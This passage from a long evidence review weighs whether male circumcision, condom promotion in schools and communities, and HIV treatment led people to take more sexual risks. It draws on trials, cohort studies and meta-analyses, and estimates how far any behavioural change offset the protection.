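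The Orange Farm trial produced the clearest sign of riskier behaviour. Circumcised men reported an average of 5.9 sexual contacts between months 4 and 12, compared with 5.0 in the control group. Between months 13 and 21, the averages were 7.5 and 6.4. Both differences remained significant under the stricter threshold that Auvert and colleagues used to account for multiple comparisons. The other behaviours they measured, including condomless sex and the number of partners outside marriage, mostly differed in the same direction, but chance could explain those differences.

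The extra contacts probably did little harm. When the researchers adjusted for all the behaviour men reported, the estimated protection rose only from 60% to 61%, perhaps because more sex with the same partner usually adds less risk than sex with a new one. If men's answers were inaccurate, though, this adjustment would be too small. If HIV risk had instead risen in proportion to the extra contacts, by about 18%, circumcision alone would have cut the risk by 66%, and the contacts would have reduced that protection to the observed 60%, an offset of about 9%. The true offset could lie between these two estimates.

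In Kisumu, both groups became more careful, but by the end the control group had changed more. At the start, 63% of men in each group had recently had condomless sex. Two years later, the figure was 51% among circumcised men and 46% among controls. Among sexually active men, consistent condom use rose from about a fifth to 36% in the circumcised group and 41% in the control group. Bailey and colleagues concluded that risk compensation had not occurred, because the gap came from controls taking fewer risks, not from circumcised men taking more.

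This reasoning is not quite sound. A control group shows what would have happened without the operation, so if circumcised men would otherwise have improved as much as the controls, the operation reduced their improvement. There are better reasons to doubt the gap. It was small at 12 and 18 months, only about half the men had reached the two-year visit when the trial stopped, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several behaviours. Even if the gap was real, 13% more men having condomless sex would offset only about 9% of a 60% protection, assuming exposure rose in the same proportion.

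The Rakai trial's results do not support the critics. Six months after enrolment, 45% of sexually active circumcised men had used no condoms, compared with 52% of controls. By two years the figure was 42% in both groups, and about 40% in each had partners outside marriage. Slightly more circumcised men than controls had sex in the first six months (79% against 77%), but they were less likely to drink alcohol when having sex.

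The HIV results provide a check on these answers because, as in PROUD, they already include any harm from riskier behaviour. If circumcised men had slowly become careless, their advantage should have shrunk with time. In Kisumu it nearly disappeared in the last six months, with 8 new infections among circumcised men and 9 among controls, but in Rakai it was largest in the second year, with 3 among circumcised men and 12 among controls. Across all three trials, there were 22 infections among circumcised men after the first year and 53 among controls, or 58% fewer. *Impact of male circumcision on risk of HIV infection in men*, a pooled analysis, found almost the same reduction, 59%, over the full trials.

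### The 18-item risk score in Kisumu

Each trial measured only a few behaviours, and these differed between trials. Mattson, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya*, aimed to measure sexual risk more thoroughly. They invited 1,780 men from the Kisumu trial to separate interviews in another building, and 1,319 agreed. The analysis covered 620 men assigned to circumcision and 689 controls.

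Interviewers asked each man about up to 12 sexual relationships from the previous six months, and repeated the interview 6 and 12 months later. They asked when each relationship began and ended, how often the man used condoms, whether money or gifts changed hands, and whether he thought his partner had other partners or HIV. From the answers, the researchers built 18 measures, such as overlapping relationships and condomless sex within a day of meeting. They combined these into a single score using item response theory, which estimates one underlying trait from many related answers. Men who had not had sex scored 0, and the highest possible score was just over 9.

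The score seems to reflect actual risk, because men who caught HIV or another infection during the study tended to have higher scores. But it still relies on what men chose to tell an interviewer.

Risk scores fell in both groups. A year after enrolment, the odds that a man had recently had sex were 59% lower than at the start, and among men who had, risk scores were 16% lower. Scores fell slightly less among circumcised men, with a difference of 3% at 12 months and an interval from a 2% greater fall to a 7% smaller one. None of the 18 behaviours differed significantly between the groups at any visit.

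Those figures are evidence against a large behavioural response, though a 7% higher score doesn't necessarily mean 7% more exposure to HIV. The share of men with no condomless partners rose from 28% to 45% among circumcised men and from 30% to 50% among controls. The difference between the groups is not significant, but it is in the same direction as the main trial's result at two years.

The researchers also tested the men for gonorrhoea, chlamydia and trichomoniasis, which they did not expect circumcision to prevent.

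| Men with at least one of the three infections | Circumcised | Control |
|---|---|---|
| At enrolment | 10% | 7% |
| New infection at 6 months | 6% | 3% |
| New infection at 12 months | 2% | 3% |

The difference at six months was borderline statistically significant. But the circumcised group already had more infections at enrolment, when the operation could hardly have changed their behaviour. Men infected at enrolment had three times the odds of a new infection later, and Mattson and colleagues suspect that untreated partners reinfected some of them. Over both follow-up visits, circumcised men had 1.25 times the adjusted odds of a new infection, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 2.00.

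That interval is too wide to support a firm conclusion. With 60% protection, doubling exposure would offset two-thirds of the benefit. The trial's HIV results are more reassuring than its tests for other infections.

### Why men in later programmes might behave differently

The trials gave men unusually strong reasons to be careful. In Kisumu, staff tested them for HIV and counselled them individually at every visit, and provided free condoms and medical care. Gray and colleagues think that similarly intensive health education in Rakai may have prevented risk compensation. Both groups received this support, so it does not obviously bias the comparison between them, but it could have restrained circumcised men who would otherwise have taken more risks.

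Trial staff also told the men that nobody yet knew whether circumcision prevented HIV, so the men had less reason to feel protected. After the trials succeeded, the World Health Organization and UNAIDS recommended circumcision in 2007, and health services began promoting it as a proven way to lower the risk. Bailey and colleagues warned that men's beliefs could change considerably once that message spread.

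However, most of the men in Kisumu had more confidence in circumcision than the official message expressed. At enrolment, 57% of the circumcision group and 56% of the control group thought it reduced the risk of HIV. A year later, 75% and 76% did. Most circumcised men therefore thought they had some protection, although they may have thought it was much less than 60%. The trial is a fair test of how men behave when they suspect they are safer, but it is weak evidence about men whom a health service has assured of protection.

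The trials also left out men who already had HIV, or kept them out of the main analysis, and the two trials of men aged 18 to 24 provide little evidence about older men. Programmes reach a wider range of people, but the recommended service still includes HIV testing, condoms and advice on safer sex. Programme studies therefore test the operation together with this support, and cannot show what would happen if a clinic offered surgery alone.

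One follow-up study falls between the two settings. Kong, Kigozi and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of Changes in Risk Behaviors During 3 Year of Posttrial Follow-up*, tracked 2,137 men who were still uncircumcised when the Rakai trial closed. Over about three years, those who then chose circumcision showed no sign of risk compensation compared with those who did not. But in a summary for the Guttmacher Institute, Hollander notes that the men had already received two years of intensive counselling during the trial. Most of those circumcised had the operation at least a year before the final assessment, so a brief rise in risk-taking could have gone unnoticed.

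### What happened in ordinary programmes?

The most informative programme study comes from Nyanza, the Kenyan province that includes Kisumu. Westercamp and Bailey followed about 1,600 newly circumcised men and about 1,600 uncircumcised men of similar ages for two years. BMJ's *Does risk compensation behaviour neutralize the benefits of voluntary medical male circumcision?* (2014) explains that they began the study after the benefit of circumcision was well established, and did not give participants unrealistic amounts of counselling.

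Circumcised men came to feel safer. The share who thought they were at high risk of HIV fell from 30% to 14%, compared with a fall from 24% to 21% among uncircumcised men. Feeling safer mostly didn't lead to the riskier behaviour that critics expected. Specific risk behaviours declined similarly in both groups. Condom use at last sex increased in both, and more so among circumcised men. Men aged 18 to 24 became more sexually active whether or not they were circumcised.

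The men chose whether to be circumcised. *Penile coital injuries in men decline after circumcision*, another paper from the same cohort, describes the comparison group as men who had declined the operation. Men who seek circumcision may already be trying to protect their health, and could have started using condoms more anyway. They also received counselling at the clinic. The study therefore can't show that circumcision made men more careful. It is stronger evidence against a large rise in risk-taking, because self-selection and counselling would have had to offset such a rise almost completely across several behaviours.

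Two smaller studies had no uncircumcised comparison group. In *Sexual risk compensation following voluntary medical male circumcision*, Spees, Wirth and colleagues (2020) enrolled 523 men at government clinics in Gaborone, Botswana, and surveyed 368 of them again about their behaviour three months after surgery. About 23% reported fewer partners in the past month than before the operation, and 19% reported more. Of the men who'd had overlapping relationships before surgery, 52% no longer did, while 19% of the others had started to. These figures imply the share with overlapping relationships fell from 31% to about 28%.

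Three months is a short time to look for this change. Men are usually advised to avoid sex for six weeks after the operation, and the question about overlapping relationships covered the previous three months, so healing alone could have lowered the second figure. The question about partners in the past month avoids most of this problem, and the answers to it showed no clear increase either. More than a quarter of the men did not provide follow-up data, so the researchers gave extra weight to the answers of those who most resembled the missing men.

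The other small study was done at a busy clinic in Soweto, near Johannesburg. *Voluntary medical male circumcision (VMMC) for prevention of heterosexual transmission of HIV* (Mukudu, Dietrich and colleagues, 2019) compared men's answers before circumcision with their answers a year later.

| Men in Soweto | Before | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Had vaginal sex in the past year | 79% | 88% |
| More than one current partner | 30% | 30% |
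| Used a condom at last sex | 39% | 48% |
| Felt at risk of HIV | 70% | 84% |

More men were having sex, but much of the increase was among the younger men, who were by then a year older. Surprisingly, men in Soweto (last row) felt more at risk after the operation, perhaps because of the HIV testing and education that came with it. If so, the study is weak evidence of how men behave when circumcision makes them feel safe. It also lost more than half of its 496 participants. The riskier men may have been more likely to drop out, since 14% of the men missing from the analysis had recently been treated for an STI, compared with 2% of those in it.

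In *Association between medical male circumcision and HIV risk compensation among heterosexual men*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2021) combined 27 studies with 99,292 men, mostly in Africa. Circumcised men had 0.91 times the odds of condomless sex (interval 0.80 to 1.05) and 1.02 times the odds of having several partners (0.88 to 1.18). The results were similar in studies conducted after 2007, when men could have known that the operation worked.

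The studies behind these averages disagreed widely. Around 90% of the variation between their results reflected real differences rather than chance. Sixteen of the 27 were surveys at a single point in time, so self-selection could have biased their results in either direction. Mukudu and colleagues cite a Ugandan study of this type in which circumcised men took more risks.

Results from the trials and cohort studies in the review were much more consistent. Circumcised men's odds of condomless sex were 0.95 times those of other men at six months but 1.12 times at two years or later. Neither difference was statistically significant. Gao and colleagues suggest that the effect of health education may have worn off. If 61% of uncircumcised men had condomless sex, the median across the studies, an odds ratio of 1.12 would mean that about 64% of circumcised men did. That would offset roughly 3%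 of the benefit if exposure rose by the same proportion, although these percentages would not reflect any increase in how often each man had condomless sex.

More recent findings are less uniform. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, a review by Bershteyn, Mudimu and colleagues (2022), cites five studies that found no risk compensation, four with possible evidence of it and one in which men had more partners but also used condoms more. It also cites a pooled analysis of trials and cohorts that found none for at least two years. Given the contrary studies, some groups of men may have taken more risks. But protection against HIV in follow-up studies and community cohorts has remained similar to that in the trials, which would be hard to explain if riskier behavior had offset much of it.

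Promoting circumcision might also change the behaviour of people beyond the clinics. Shi, Li and Dushoff (2017), in *Evidence that promotion of male circumcision did not lead to sexual risk*, used surveys from ten African countries to compare the gap in sexual behaviour between circumcised and uncircumcised men before and after promotion began. They found no sign of risk compensation. Most circumcised men in the earlier surveys must have had the operation for religious, cultural or other reasons, so the comparison partly concerns men who learned that an operation they had already had was protecting them. The comparison would also miss any change that affected both groups equally.

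### What do men do when they learn that circumcision protects them?

Telling only some men that circumcision lowers the risk of HIV separates the effect of feeling protected from the effects of surgery and clinic visits. In *Responding to Risk* (2016), the economists Godlonton, Munthali and Thornton randomly chose which of about 1,200 men in rural Malawi would hear this. Some of the men were already circumcised and others were not.

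The same news should encourage riskier sex among circumcised men, who learn that they are safer than they thought, and safer sex among uncircumcised men, who learn that they are in more danger than circumcised men. Godlonton and colleagues found no evidence that circumcised men responded with riskier sex, but uncircumcised men did practise safer sex.

This may help explain the puzzling gap at the end of the Kisumu trial. Bailey and colleagues had suggested that some controls became more careful because they thought being uncircumcised put them at greater risk. If so, part of the gap comes from the controls' extra caution, and comparing the groups overstates the risks that circumcised men added. The news would have protected men who had not yet had the operation by making them more careful, whereas Cassell and colleagues feared that unprotected people would become less careful.

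In the Kisumu sub-study, Mattson and colleagues found that men who believed circumcision was protective had almost exactly the same risk scores as men who did not, but they combined circumcised and uncircumcised men in this comparison. If the belief made circumcised men bolder and uncircumcised men more cautious, the two effects could have cancelled out.

In *Is Sex Like Driving?*, Wilson, Xiong and Mattson (2014) reanalysed the Kisumu data to try to separate men's response to a lower perceived risk of HIV from other effects of circumcision. Feeling safer appeared to lead men to take fewer sexual risks, which they attributed partly to men becoming less fatalistic about HIV. Circumcision also seemed to increase sexual risk-taking through another effect unrelated to HIV risk.

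The finding is intriguing but needs more caution than the Malawi result, because the trial randomised circumcision, not beliefs. Men who think the operation protects them may differ in other ways from men who don't. The Malawi study tests the effect of information more cleanly, but hearing a fact once is a weaker experience than choosing surgery and living with the result.

### What do women believe about circumcised partners?

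A woman can also change her behaviour after her partner is circumcised, although the operation protects her much less directly than it protects him. It lowers an uninfected man's chance of catching HIV, so over time he is less likely to pass it on. It does not help her if he already has the virus. *Circumcision in HIV-infected men and its effect on HIV transmission* (2009), a randomised trial of 922 men with HIV in Rakai, found no reduction in transmission to their female partners.

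Many Kenyan women did feel safer. According to FHI 360 (2024), a health research organisation, 84% of women whose partners had recently been circumcised thought they had little or no chance of becoming infected, and 38% of those women, or about a third of all the women asked, credited the operation. Women were also more likely than men to agree, for example, that circumcision makes condoms less necessary.

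Such a belief is sometimes correct. A woman who knows her partner tested negative before the operation has some reason to expect a lower risk in future. Without that knowledge, she may be relying on protection she doesn't have. Gao and colleagues cite a Zambian study in which 30% to 40% of women wrongly thought circumcision fully protected men.

It is unclear whether these beliefs change women's behaviour. Bershteyn and colleagues report that women who knew about circumcision for HIV prevention used condoms less or had more partners in some studies, but they consider this effect poorly understood. The trials and cohorts relied on men's reports of their own behaviour, so they would not show whether women became less careful with other partners.

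Men may not correct the misunderstanding. In Botswana, 83% of the men about to have the operation knew that it would partly protect them from HIV. Only 11% said that it does not change a woman's chance of catching HIV from a man, which the researchers counted as the correct answer.

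## Did promoting condoms lead to more sex or more partners?

Giving teenagers condoms doesn't seem to have led more of them to have sex. Surveys of American high schools in the 1990s mostly found similar or lower rates of sexual activity at those that handed out condoms. The evidence about partners is less settled. Most programmes that taught people to use condoms left the number of partners unchanged or reduced it, but in a trial in Kampala, Uganda, young men who received condom training reported more partners afterwards. Economists have linked some American school programmes to more teenage births, which could have happened without any increase in sexual activity.

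Critics of condom promotion predicted that young people who would otherwise have waited would start having sex, and that people already having sex would take more partners. A teenager who would otherwise have abstained takes on some risk even with careful condom use. For someone already sexually active, condoms lower the risk of each act, so the change in their overall risk depends on how many acts and partners are added.

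### Protection that people choose each time

A condom protects only during the act in which a couple uses it, whereas HPV vaccination and circumcision keep working whatever a person does later. Some PrEP users stopped using condoms and still felt safe, but people who rely on condoms for protection can't do that. Any risk compensation from condoms therefore has to come through more sex, more partners or riskier partners. Seat belts, which Richens and colleagues compare with condoms, also need fastening on every trip, but a driver can do that out of habit and without anyone else's agreement.

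Promotion can therefore change both how often people use condoms and how much sex they have. Suppose a condom lowers the risk of an act by a share e, and people use condoms for a share u₁ of acts before a campaign and u₂ afterwards. If the number of acts rises by a proportion k, then:

remaining risk = (1 + k)(1 − e × u₂) / (1 − e × u₁)

break-even k = e(u₂ − u₁) / (1 − e × u₂)

With e at 90%, chosen for illustration, the break-even increase depends heavily on how far the campaign raises condom use.

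| Share of acts with a condom, before and after | Break-even increase in acts |
|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 12% |
| 50% to 60% | 20% |
| 50% to 80% | 96% |
| 80% to 100% | 180% |

The break-even increase is 900% for a vaccine that works 90% of the time, but it can be 12% for a campaign promoting an equally effective condom, because the campaign may persuade people to use condoms for only a few more sex acts. Low use is common. In *HIV incidence and sexually transmitted disease prevalence associated with condom use*, Ahmed, Lutalo and colleagues followed 17,264 sexually active people in Rakai, Uganda, and only 4.4% reported using condoms consistently.

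The formula assumes that people use condoms as often in the additional acts as in the rest. They may use condoms more often in the additional acts if condoms made those acts possible. If couples used condoms in half of 100 acts, 50 more acts would raise their total risk by 9% if they used a condom every time, but by 91% if they never did. Dale O'Leary argues that condom use slips after a few months while the partners remain, which would move couples from the first case to the second.

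### Did free condoms lead more students to have sex?

*The Effects of School-Based Condom Availability Programs (CAPs) on Condom Acquisition, Use* (Wang, Lurie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed nine studies of schools that gave out condoms, eight in the United States and one in Tijuana, Mexico. None found a significant increase in sexual activity, and three found a decrease on at least one measure. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be high in three studies, medium in five and low in one. All nine relied on students' self-reports.

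Not all nine studies can test whether free condoms encourage sex. One compared ordinary condom programmes with improved ones, so every school in it already offered condoms. Another surveyed only students who had already had sex. A third compared 152 students at one Colorado school with an estimate for the whole state. Five larger American comparisons are more useful.

| Place | Comparison | Students having sex | Condom use |
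|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Chicago | Schools with condoms and schools without | Boys 57.2% and 57.1%; girls 39.6% and 37.6% | Odds of use at last sex 1.36 times as high in New York |
| Seattle | Before and two years later | In last three months: 32% to 28% (national: 35% to 36%) | At last sex: 57% to 51% (national: 53% to 56%) |
| Los Angeles | One school, before and a year later | Ever: boys 55.8% to 55.0%; girls 45.4% to 46.1% | Every time: boys 37% to 50%; girls 27% to 32% |
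| Massachusetts | 9 schools with condoms and 50 without | Ever: 42% and 49% | At last sex: 72% and 56% |
| Philadelphia | 9 schools, before and after | Ever: 64.0% to 57.6% (other schools: 55.7% to 58.8%) | At last sex: 52.2% to 58.0% (other schools: 61.9% to 64.6%) |

*Condom availability in New York City public high schools* (Guttmacher, Lieberman and colleagues, 1997) compared surveys of 7,119 students in New York, where the schools provided condoms, and 5,738 in Chicago, where they did not. Among students who'd had three or more partners in the past six months, those in New York had 1.85 times the odds of having used a condom at last sex, so the programme may have helped most among the students at highest risk. But the researchers surveyed both cities only after the programme had begun, and the cities may have differed beforehand.

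The result for girls is also less precise than the sample size suggests. If half the students were girls and their answers were independent, the confidence interval for the gap of 2 percentage points runs from about 0.4 points lower in New York to 4.4 points higher. The true interval is wider because students at the same school tend to give similar answers. The study therefore rules out a large increase in sexual activity but not a small one.

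*The impact of condom distribution in Seattle schools on sexual behavior* (Kirby, Brener and colleagues, 1999) found that recent sexual activity and condom use both fell significantly compared with national trends, a combination neither side had predicted. Students took 133,711 condoms from ten schools over two years, between four and five per student each year. Almost all came from free baskets, with 2,526 from vending machines.

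These changes roughly cancelled out. Before the programme, 32% of students had recently had sex, and 43% of those had not used a condom the last time, or about 14% of all students. Two years later, 28% had recently had sex and 49% of those had not used a condom, again about 14% of all students. Wang and colleagues report a suggestion that students took school condoms instead of getting them elsewhere. That would explain why handing out so many condoms didn't increase their use, but not why condom use fell. Things other than the programme could have changed in those two years, so Seattle students may have differed from the national sample in other ways.

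The Los Angeles programme was the least embarrassing to use, because students could take condoms from baskets without speaking to anyone or giving a name. If access alone encouraged sex, it should have done so there. Schuster, Bell and colleagues (1998), in *Impact of a High School Condom Availability Program on Sexual Attitudes*, found almost no change in the share of students who had had sex. Among sexually experienced students, the share with three or more partners went from 51% to 48% for boys and from 38% to 35% for girls. However, 98% of eligible students answered the first survey and only 59% answered the second. If sexually active students were more likely to miss the second survey, an increase could have gone unnoticed.

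The evidence that seems most favourable to condom programmes comes from Massachusetts. Blake, Ledsky and colleagues (2003), in *Condom Availability Programs in Massachusetts High Schools*, surveyed 4,166 students and found less sexual activity and more condom use in schools that provided condoms. Sexually active students in both groups of schools averaged 2.8 lifetime partners. These comparisons adjusted for age, sex, race and local conditions.

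The condoms probably did not cause much of the 16-point gap in condom use, because students in schools with condoms were hardly more likely than the others to say that they would get condoms at school (38.9% against 38.5%) or that condoms were easy to obtain (91% against 89%). The schools also taught different things. In those with condoms, 61% of students had learned at school how to use one, compared with 48% elsewhere, and 68% had heard a talk by someone with AIDS, compared with 46%. The gaps remained after adjusting for condom instruction, but this adjustment could not account for other differences between communities that accepted condom programmes and those that did not.

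The largest effect, from a study in Tijuana, is probably the least reliable measure of what condoms do, although Wang and colleagues gave the study their best rating for bias. Researchers gave one school condoms, one prevention workshops, one both and one neither. Students in each of the three programme schools started having sex at only 12% to 14% of the rate in the fourth. Three different programmes would be unlikely to have such large and nearly identical effects. With only one school per condition and 320 students in total, a more likely explanation is that the fourth school was unusual.

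### Condoms taught as part of a wider programme

Much more research covers programmes that taught people about condoms and HIV together. Smoak and colleagues (2006) combined 174 studies published between 1989 and 2003, with 116,735 participants at follow-up. aidsmap's *Condoms for HIV prevention do not lead to earlier sex, more sex* reports that programmes providing condoms had no significant effect on how often people had sex, how many partners they had, or whether abstinent people became sexually active.

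This evidence bears on both predictions and covers adults as well as teenagers. In programmes that raised condom use, participants also had fewer partners and less sex. We would expect the opposite if people offset the added safety by taking more risks. But this doesn't show that using condoms makes people want less sex. A well-run programme may persuade people both to use condoms and to have less sex, and Smoak and colleagues found that teaching people how to turn down or negotiate with a partner helped reduce the number of partners.

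Few of these programmes offered only condoms. Ninety-seven per cent gave HIV education, 74% gave counselling and testing, and the average programme lasted about four hours. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about condoms combined with teaching, but weaker evidence about making condoms available without it. It is also mostly evidence about the United States, where 84% of the studies were done.

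Programmes that recommend abstinence but also teach safer sex are a useful test of whether students take lessons about condoms as permission to ignore the advice to abstain. *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries* found no trial in which such a programme made any measured behaviour riskier. In 23 trials, participants took significantly fewer risks on at least one measure. Each trial had many measures, so some of those favourable results could be due to chance, but chance alone should also have produced some harmful ones.

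There is less evidence from poorer countries, but it points the same way. *School Based Sex Education and HIV Prevention in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* pooled four studies of partner numbers and found that students who received lessons had 0.75 times the odds of reporting more partners (interval 0.67 to 0.84). Only one of the four studies found a significant difference by itself. It had 6,877 students and the longest follow-up, three years, so the pooled result depends heavily on it.

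Reviews published in 2026 still cover sex education more than the supply of condoms. *The impact of implementation of sex education in schools* describes a South African trial in which 4.8% of adolescents who took a risk-reduction course reported sex at follow-up, compared with 7.2% of the control group, and 1.8% reported multiple partners, compared with 3.2%. *School-based interventions for sexual education and sexual violence prevention in adolescence* includes a peer-led programme that improved students' knowledge but had not changed their risk behaviour three months later. Neither result suggests that teaching adolescents about safer sex encourages them to have sex, though neither isolates the effect of condoms.

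### The Kampala trial

The main evidence that condom promotion can increase the number of partners comes from *Increasing Condom Use Without Reducing HIV Risk* (Kajubi, Kamya and colleagues, 2005). The researchers tried to recruit every man aged 18 to 30 in two poor communities on the edge of Kampala. A coin toss decided which community would receive condom workshops. They enrolled 297 men there and 201 in the other community, and interviewed them at the start and six months later, each time about the previous six months.

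The workshops lasted three hours. Nurses showed the men how to use condoms and had them practise on a model, and the men acted out ways to persuade a reluctant partner. The comparison community had only a short presentation about AIDS. Men in both communities received coupons to exchange for free condoms from local volunteers. The most popular volunteers in the workshop community were students, two of them footballers, who were available late at night. The men avoided the only woman volunteering there, partly because she lectured them about immoral behaviour.

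Demand for condoms rose sharply. Men in the workshop community redeemed an average of 110 coupons each, compared with 13 in the other community. Only about half the men in the workshop community redeemed any, so those who did averaged about 220 in six months, more than one a day. Some probably gave condoms away or never used them, so coupons are a poor measure of how much safer sex took place.

| Average per man in previous six months | Workshop community | Comparison community |
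|---|---|---|
| All partners | 2.13 to 2.44 | 2.20 to 2.03 |
| Casual partners | 1.00 to 0.90 | 1.07 to 0.85 |
| Wives and steady girlfriends (by subtraction) | 1.13 to 1.54 | 1.13 to 1.18 |
| Change in condomless partners | −0.02 | −0.13 |

The change in total partner numbers differed significantly between the two communities (p = 0.004), but the change in condomless partner numbers did not (p = 0.089). Consistent condom use rose to about 60% in both communities. The share of men who had recently had some condomless sex was 31.9% at both the start and the end in the workshop community, but fell to 22.4% in the comparison community. After adjustment for earlier behaviour, age, education and marriage, men in the workshop community had 1.48 times the odds of condomless sex, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.17).

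Kajubi and colleagues concluded that additional partners seemed to have offset the gains in condom use. They had designed the programme to reduce HIV risk and expected it to work, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result. The result also fits the critics' second prediction better than any finding from the school studies.

Critics expected safer-seeming sex to encourage casual encounters, but the number of casual partners fell slightly in the workshop community. The whole increase in partners was in wives and steady girlfriends. Some men may have had more long-term relationships at once, which can spread HIV quickly. Others may have started describing casual partners as girlfriends, though relabelling could not raise the total.

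The men reported an average of 0.31 more partners than before, but their number of condomless partners hardly changed. On average, then, the extra partners were ones with whom the men said they always used condoms. If their reports were accurate, their own risk rose only slightly, because condoms don't remove all risk. The programme looks like a failure mainly because men in the comparison community had reduced their risk and these men had not.

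Using that comparison to estimate an offset assumes that the two communities would have changed in the same way without the workshops, which a single coin toss can't ensure. With only one community in each condition, anything else that affected the men in one of them during those months would look like an effect of the workshops. The p-value of 0.004 means that the men in the two communities probably did change differently, but it doesn't identify the cause. More men in the workshop community were married (24% against 15%) and fewer had secondary or higher education (68% against 81%). Adjusting for this hardly changed the result for condomless sex, but the researchers accept that other differences could have been responsible.

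Dropout adds doubt, since 28% of men in the workshop community and 18% in the other missed the second interview. A minority of men may also account for the average change, because the median man in each community reported no change in partners. Men who had spent three hours discussing sex might have become more willing to mention all their partners, and the researchers took no blood tests or swabs that could have checked the answers. I would treat the trial as a serious warning, but not as an estimate of how many partners a condom campaign adds.

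Evidence from elsewhere shows that condom use and partner numbers don't always rise together. In a community near Kampala, the share of men with two or more partners in six months fell from 43% in 1987 to 12% in 1992, according to *Changes in sexual behaviour leading to the decline in the prevalence*, a review of Uganda's falling HIV rate. Condom use rose in all 11 of the review's Ugandan studies that repeatedly surveyed the same kind of people. People were responding to a frightening epidemic, which may have led them both to have fewer partners and to use condoms. We therefore can't tell from these data whether they would have reduced their partners further without condoms.

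In one township of Livingstone, Zambia, a later programme trained young people to supply condoms to bars and guest houses where people met new partners, and to talk to the customers. *Targeting condom distribution at high risk places increases condom utilization* (Sandøy, Zyaambo and colleagues, 2012) reports that recent condom use among customers rose from 57% to 84% there between 2005 and 2010, and from 55% to 68% in a comparison township. Reported sexual risk-taking fell in both townships.

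This result is more encouraging than the one from Kampala, but the study was not a stronger test. The researchers chose the programme township because most of the active volunteers came from it, and they interviewed different customers in the two surveys. Many customers would have found the condoms without hearing the advice, because the volunteers usually visited on weekday mornings, when the bars were quiet. If the condoms alone had strongly encouraged people to take more partners, these customers should have shown some sign of it.

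### Why might teenage births have risen?

Surveys of students can miss effects that show up in birth records. *The Incidental Fertility Effects of School Condom Distribution Programs* (Buckles and Hungerman, 2018) compared American counties over time as teenagers' exposure to school condom programmes changed, and found that access to condoms at school increased teenage births by about 12%. Most earlier studies of other contraceptives had found that better access reduced teenage births.

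The comparison doesn't rely on students reporting their sexual behaviour honestly, but it does assume that, without the programmes, births would have followed similar trends in both groups of counties. School boards did not adopt the programmes at random, and if they acted because teenage pregnancy or HIV was getting worse locally, births might have risen faster there anyway.

The school surveys do not show a large enough rise in the share of teenagers having sex to explain a 12% increase in births. If 45% were sexually active and each faced the same chance of giving birth as before, that share would have to reach just over 50%. In Seattle, Massachusetts and Philadelphia, the differences went the other way. Teenagers who were already sexually active could have had sex more often, although the number of times students in Los Angeles had sex hardly changed.

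Students might also have replaced a more reliable contraceptive with condoms. In Massachusetts, condom use at last sex was 16 percentage points higher in schools with programmes, but the share of sexually active students using no contraception was only about 4 points lower (19% against 23%). Apparently, most of the additional condom users would otherwise have used another method. Switching from the pill to condoms helps protect against HIV, which the pill does not prevent, but it can make pregnancy more likely because the pill is more reliable in ordinary use. In both groups of schools, 12% of sexually active students had been pregnant or had made someone pregnant.

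Switching could explain why a condom programme fails to reduce pregnancies. The programme would raise them only if switching caused more pregnancies than condoms prevented among students who had previously used nothing. The Massachusetts figures don't show this, and they come from a single survey of schools that also differed in other ways. Switching also isn't risk compensation in the usual sense, because a girl who leaves the pill for condoms may be trying to protect herself from infection as well as pregnancy.

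Counselling may also have mattered. WORLD's *For ’90s teens, free condoms led to more pregnancies*, a report in a Christian news magazine on an earlier version of the study, put the increase in births at 10% and said it was weaker, and in some cases reversed, where schools combined condoms with counselling and instruction. A nurse who hands over a condom can show a student how to use it, advise her to keep taking the pill, or discuss whether she wants to have sex at all, none of which happens when a student takes one from a basket.

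Counselling may not explain the whole difference. Schools that required it could have differed in many other ways, since nobody assigned the requirement at random. According to WORLD, two-thirds of the programmes had mandatory counselling. If all programmes reached similar numbers of teenagers and those with counselling had no effect, the remaining third would have needed to raise births by about 30% for the average to be 10%. If counselling reversed the effect, the rise elsewhere would have been larger still. Free condoms would have to change behaviour a great deal to cause such a rise, so either the programmes without counselling covered far more teenagers or something besides condoms was pushing up births in those places.

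Some commentators took the finding as support for offering condoms with counselling. But Valerie Huber, who led an organisation promoting abstinence education, replied that schools in 2016 should not be guided by results from large urban districts in 1992 and 1993. Buckles and Hungerman also cautioned that programmes in today's schools might have different effects. The same caution applies to the surveys that found no increase in sexual activity, because they date from the same decade.

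American teenagers have since become much less likely to have sex. *Changes in knowledge of safe sex and sexual behaviour*, a 2025 study of Chinese students, cites national figures showing that the share of American high-school boys who'd had intercourse fell from 47% in 2013 to 32% in 2023. A school that offered free condoms now would have fewer students who needed them right away and more who had not yet started having sex, so even a small effect on when students start could matter more than it did in the 1990s.

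## Where has offsetting been found, and how sound is that evidence?

Researchers have found large changes in behaviour with better HIV treatment, diaphragms and anti-lock brakes, and smaller changes with some cycle helmets. Several of these results come from randomised trials, so weak study design can't explain them all. The evidence that such changes completely offset the protection is much weaker. The best-known claim of a complete offset, about car safety rules, has not held up well, and the diaphragm trial is hard to interpret because the diaphragm may never have protected women.

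### HIV treatment and the number of partners

New drugs reduced deaths from HIV in the United States, but new infections rose over the same period. In *HIV Breakthroughs and Risky Sexual Behavior*, Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006) argue that the treatments helped cause the rise. They estimate that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sex partners, and that a change of that size would raise the risk of infection for people without HIV by at least 44%.

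Comparing treated patients with untreated ones could easily mislead, because people who are already ill are more likely to get treatment and less likely to be looking for partners. The economists instead used differences in states' eligibility rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Of two people with the same illness and income living in different states, only one might have insurance that paid for the drugs. The state rules served the same purpose as the randomised referral in the Dakar trial. Suppose treatment was 10 percentage points more common in states with generous rules, and people with HIV there averaged 0.2 more partners (invented figures). Dividing 0.2 by 0.1 gives two extra partners for each person treated because of the rules.

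The method works only if Medicaid rules affect people's sex lives only through HIV treatment. That is a stronger assumption than in Dakar, because nobody assigned the rules at random. States with generous rules may also have had larger cities with more places to meet partners, and insurance can improve a person's health and finances in ways unrelated to HIV drugs. The estimate also describes people whose treatment depended on Medicaid, who may differ from better-off patients.

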